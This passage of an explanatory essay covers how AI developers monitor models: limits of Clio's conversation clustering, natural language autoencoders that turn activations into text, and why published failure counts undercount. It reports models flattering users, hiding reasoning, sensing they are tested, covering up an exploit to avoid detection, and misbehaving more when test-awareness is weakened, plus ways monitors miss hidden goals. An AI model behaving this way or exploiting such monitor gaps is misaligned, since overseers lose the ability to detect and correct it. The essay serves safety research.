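Clio is also much better at finding common patterns than rare ones. For privacy, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Like an ordinary classifier, k-means has no "unknown" category, so it assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, however far away that is. Suppose 10 conversations in a million involve a new kind of harm, and Clio sorts the million into 5,000 groups. The average group contains 200 conversations, so the 10 could easily end up in larger groups whose descriptions, written from samples, don't mention them.

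Clio's findings also depend on what it summarizes. If it groups conversations by what the user asked for, flattering answers would be spread across recipes, essays and relationship advice, and no group would stand out. Analysts could instead ask for a summary of how the assistant treated the user, but they would first have to think of that question. Clio might therefore have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, although nobody has tested this.

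Some conversations aren't available for analysis. The published usage results exclude business customers. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some traffic from developers who build on its models, but exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

Clio studies conversations after they happen. Developers can also replay past conversations with a new model before releasing it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, lists this among the ways to measure misbehaviour more accurately. The replayed prompts reflect real use better than a test bank does, but someone still has to recognise a bad answer.

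### Turning internal activity into text

A model may also misbehave for reasons that appear in neither its answers nor its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's activations.

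One method is the natural language autoencoder, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a pair of models adapted from copies of the monitored one. The verbaliser receives a list of activations h and writes a short English description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to work out the original activations. Training minimises the average of

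1 − cos(reconstruction from z, h),

where cos is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If h is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the error is 0.04. A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training became unstable when both models started as exact copies of the monitored model. Developers therefore first train them on Claude-written summaries of the text preceding each set of activations.

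Descriptions of models' internal activity have revealed things that ordinary tests missed. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that they exposed unspoken awareness of being tested during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a case in which a model cleaned up after an exploit and the descriptions characterised this as an attempt to avoid detection. Altering internal activity has also changed test results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% after researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested.

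A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a complete description. Suppose the part of h that indicates a hidden goal accounts for 1% of its squared length and is at right angles to the rest. A description that omits this part can still give a reconstruction whose cosine similarity with h is √0.99, or about 0.995, so training hardly penalises the omission. The description can also be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes how, under an earlier method of labelling parts of networks, a label could predict activity well by capturing something merely correlated with its cause. Such a label may fail when the data change.

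*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore tests the descriptions on tasks an auditor might face. One tests whether they reveal information that the model recognises but can't report, and another whether they show that the model has made something up. The paper also adds training to reduce unsupported claims. To reduce the computation needed for long transcripts, it averages activations before describing them, but this may hide brief signs, as averaging does with perplexity.

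The verbaliser needs no list of harms, but a person or model still has to read its descriptions and decide which are alarming. If a guard model does this, its training examples limit what it will recognise, as they do when it reads ordinary conversations. If developers penalised alarming descriptions during training, they could repeat Google's mistake one level deeper in the network.

Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, given how much a description can leave out.

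### Failures missing from the record

All these cases come from failures that somebody noticed. Stories about Clio, for example, can describe only the patterns that analysts found. Even a failure that leaves a complete record can go unnoticed until someone searches for it. The four incidents covered by Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, were already in stored transcripts before the search.

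Developers also choose what to publish. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about a change that so many ChatGPT users could see, but few people outside Google would have known about a small experimental run if the company hadn't described it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report that offers "examples" of unintended actions by the company's models. Readers can learn from examples that such actions happen, but they can't calculate how often.

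Counting published failures can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose company A has 25 failures, notices half of them and publishes 80% of those, which makes 10. Company B has 40 failures, notices a tenth of them and publishes half of those, which makes 2. B looks five times safer despite having more failures, because it notices and publishes a smaller share of them.

A developer can estimate how many failures it has missed by comparing two independent searches, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If a monitor finds 20 failures, user reports reveal 15 and 5 appear in both, then user reports caught a quarter of the monitor's 20. If they also caught a quarter of all failures, there were about 60 in total, and both searches missed about 30. The real number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones.
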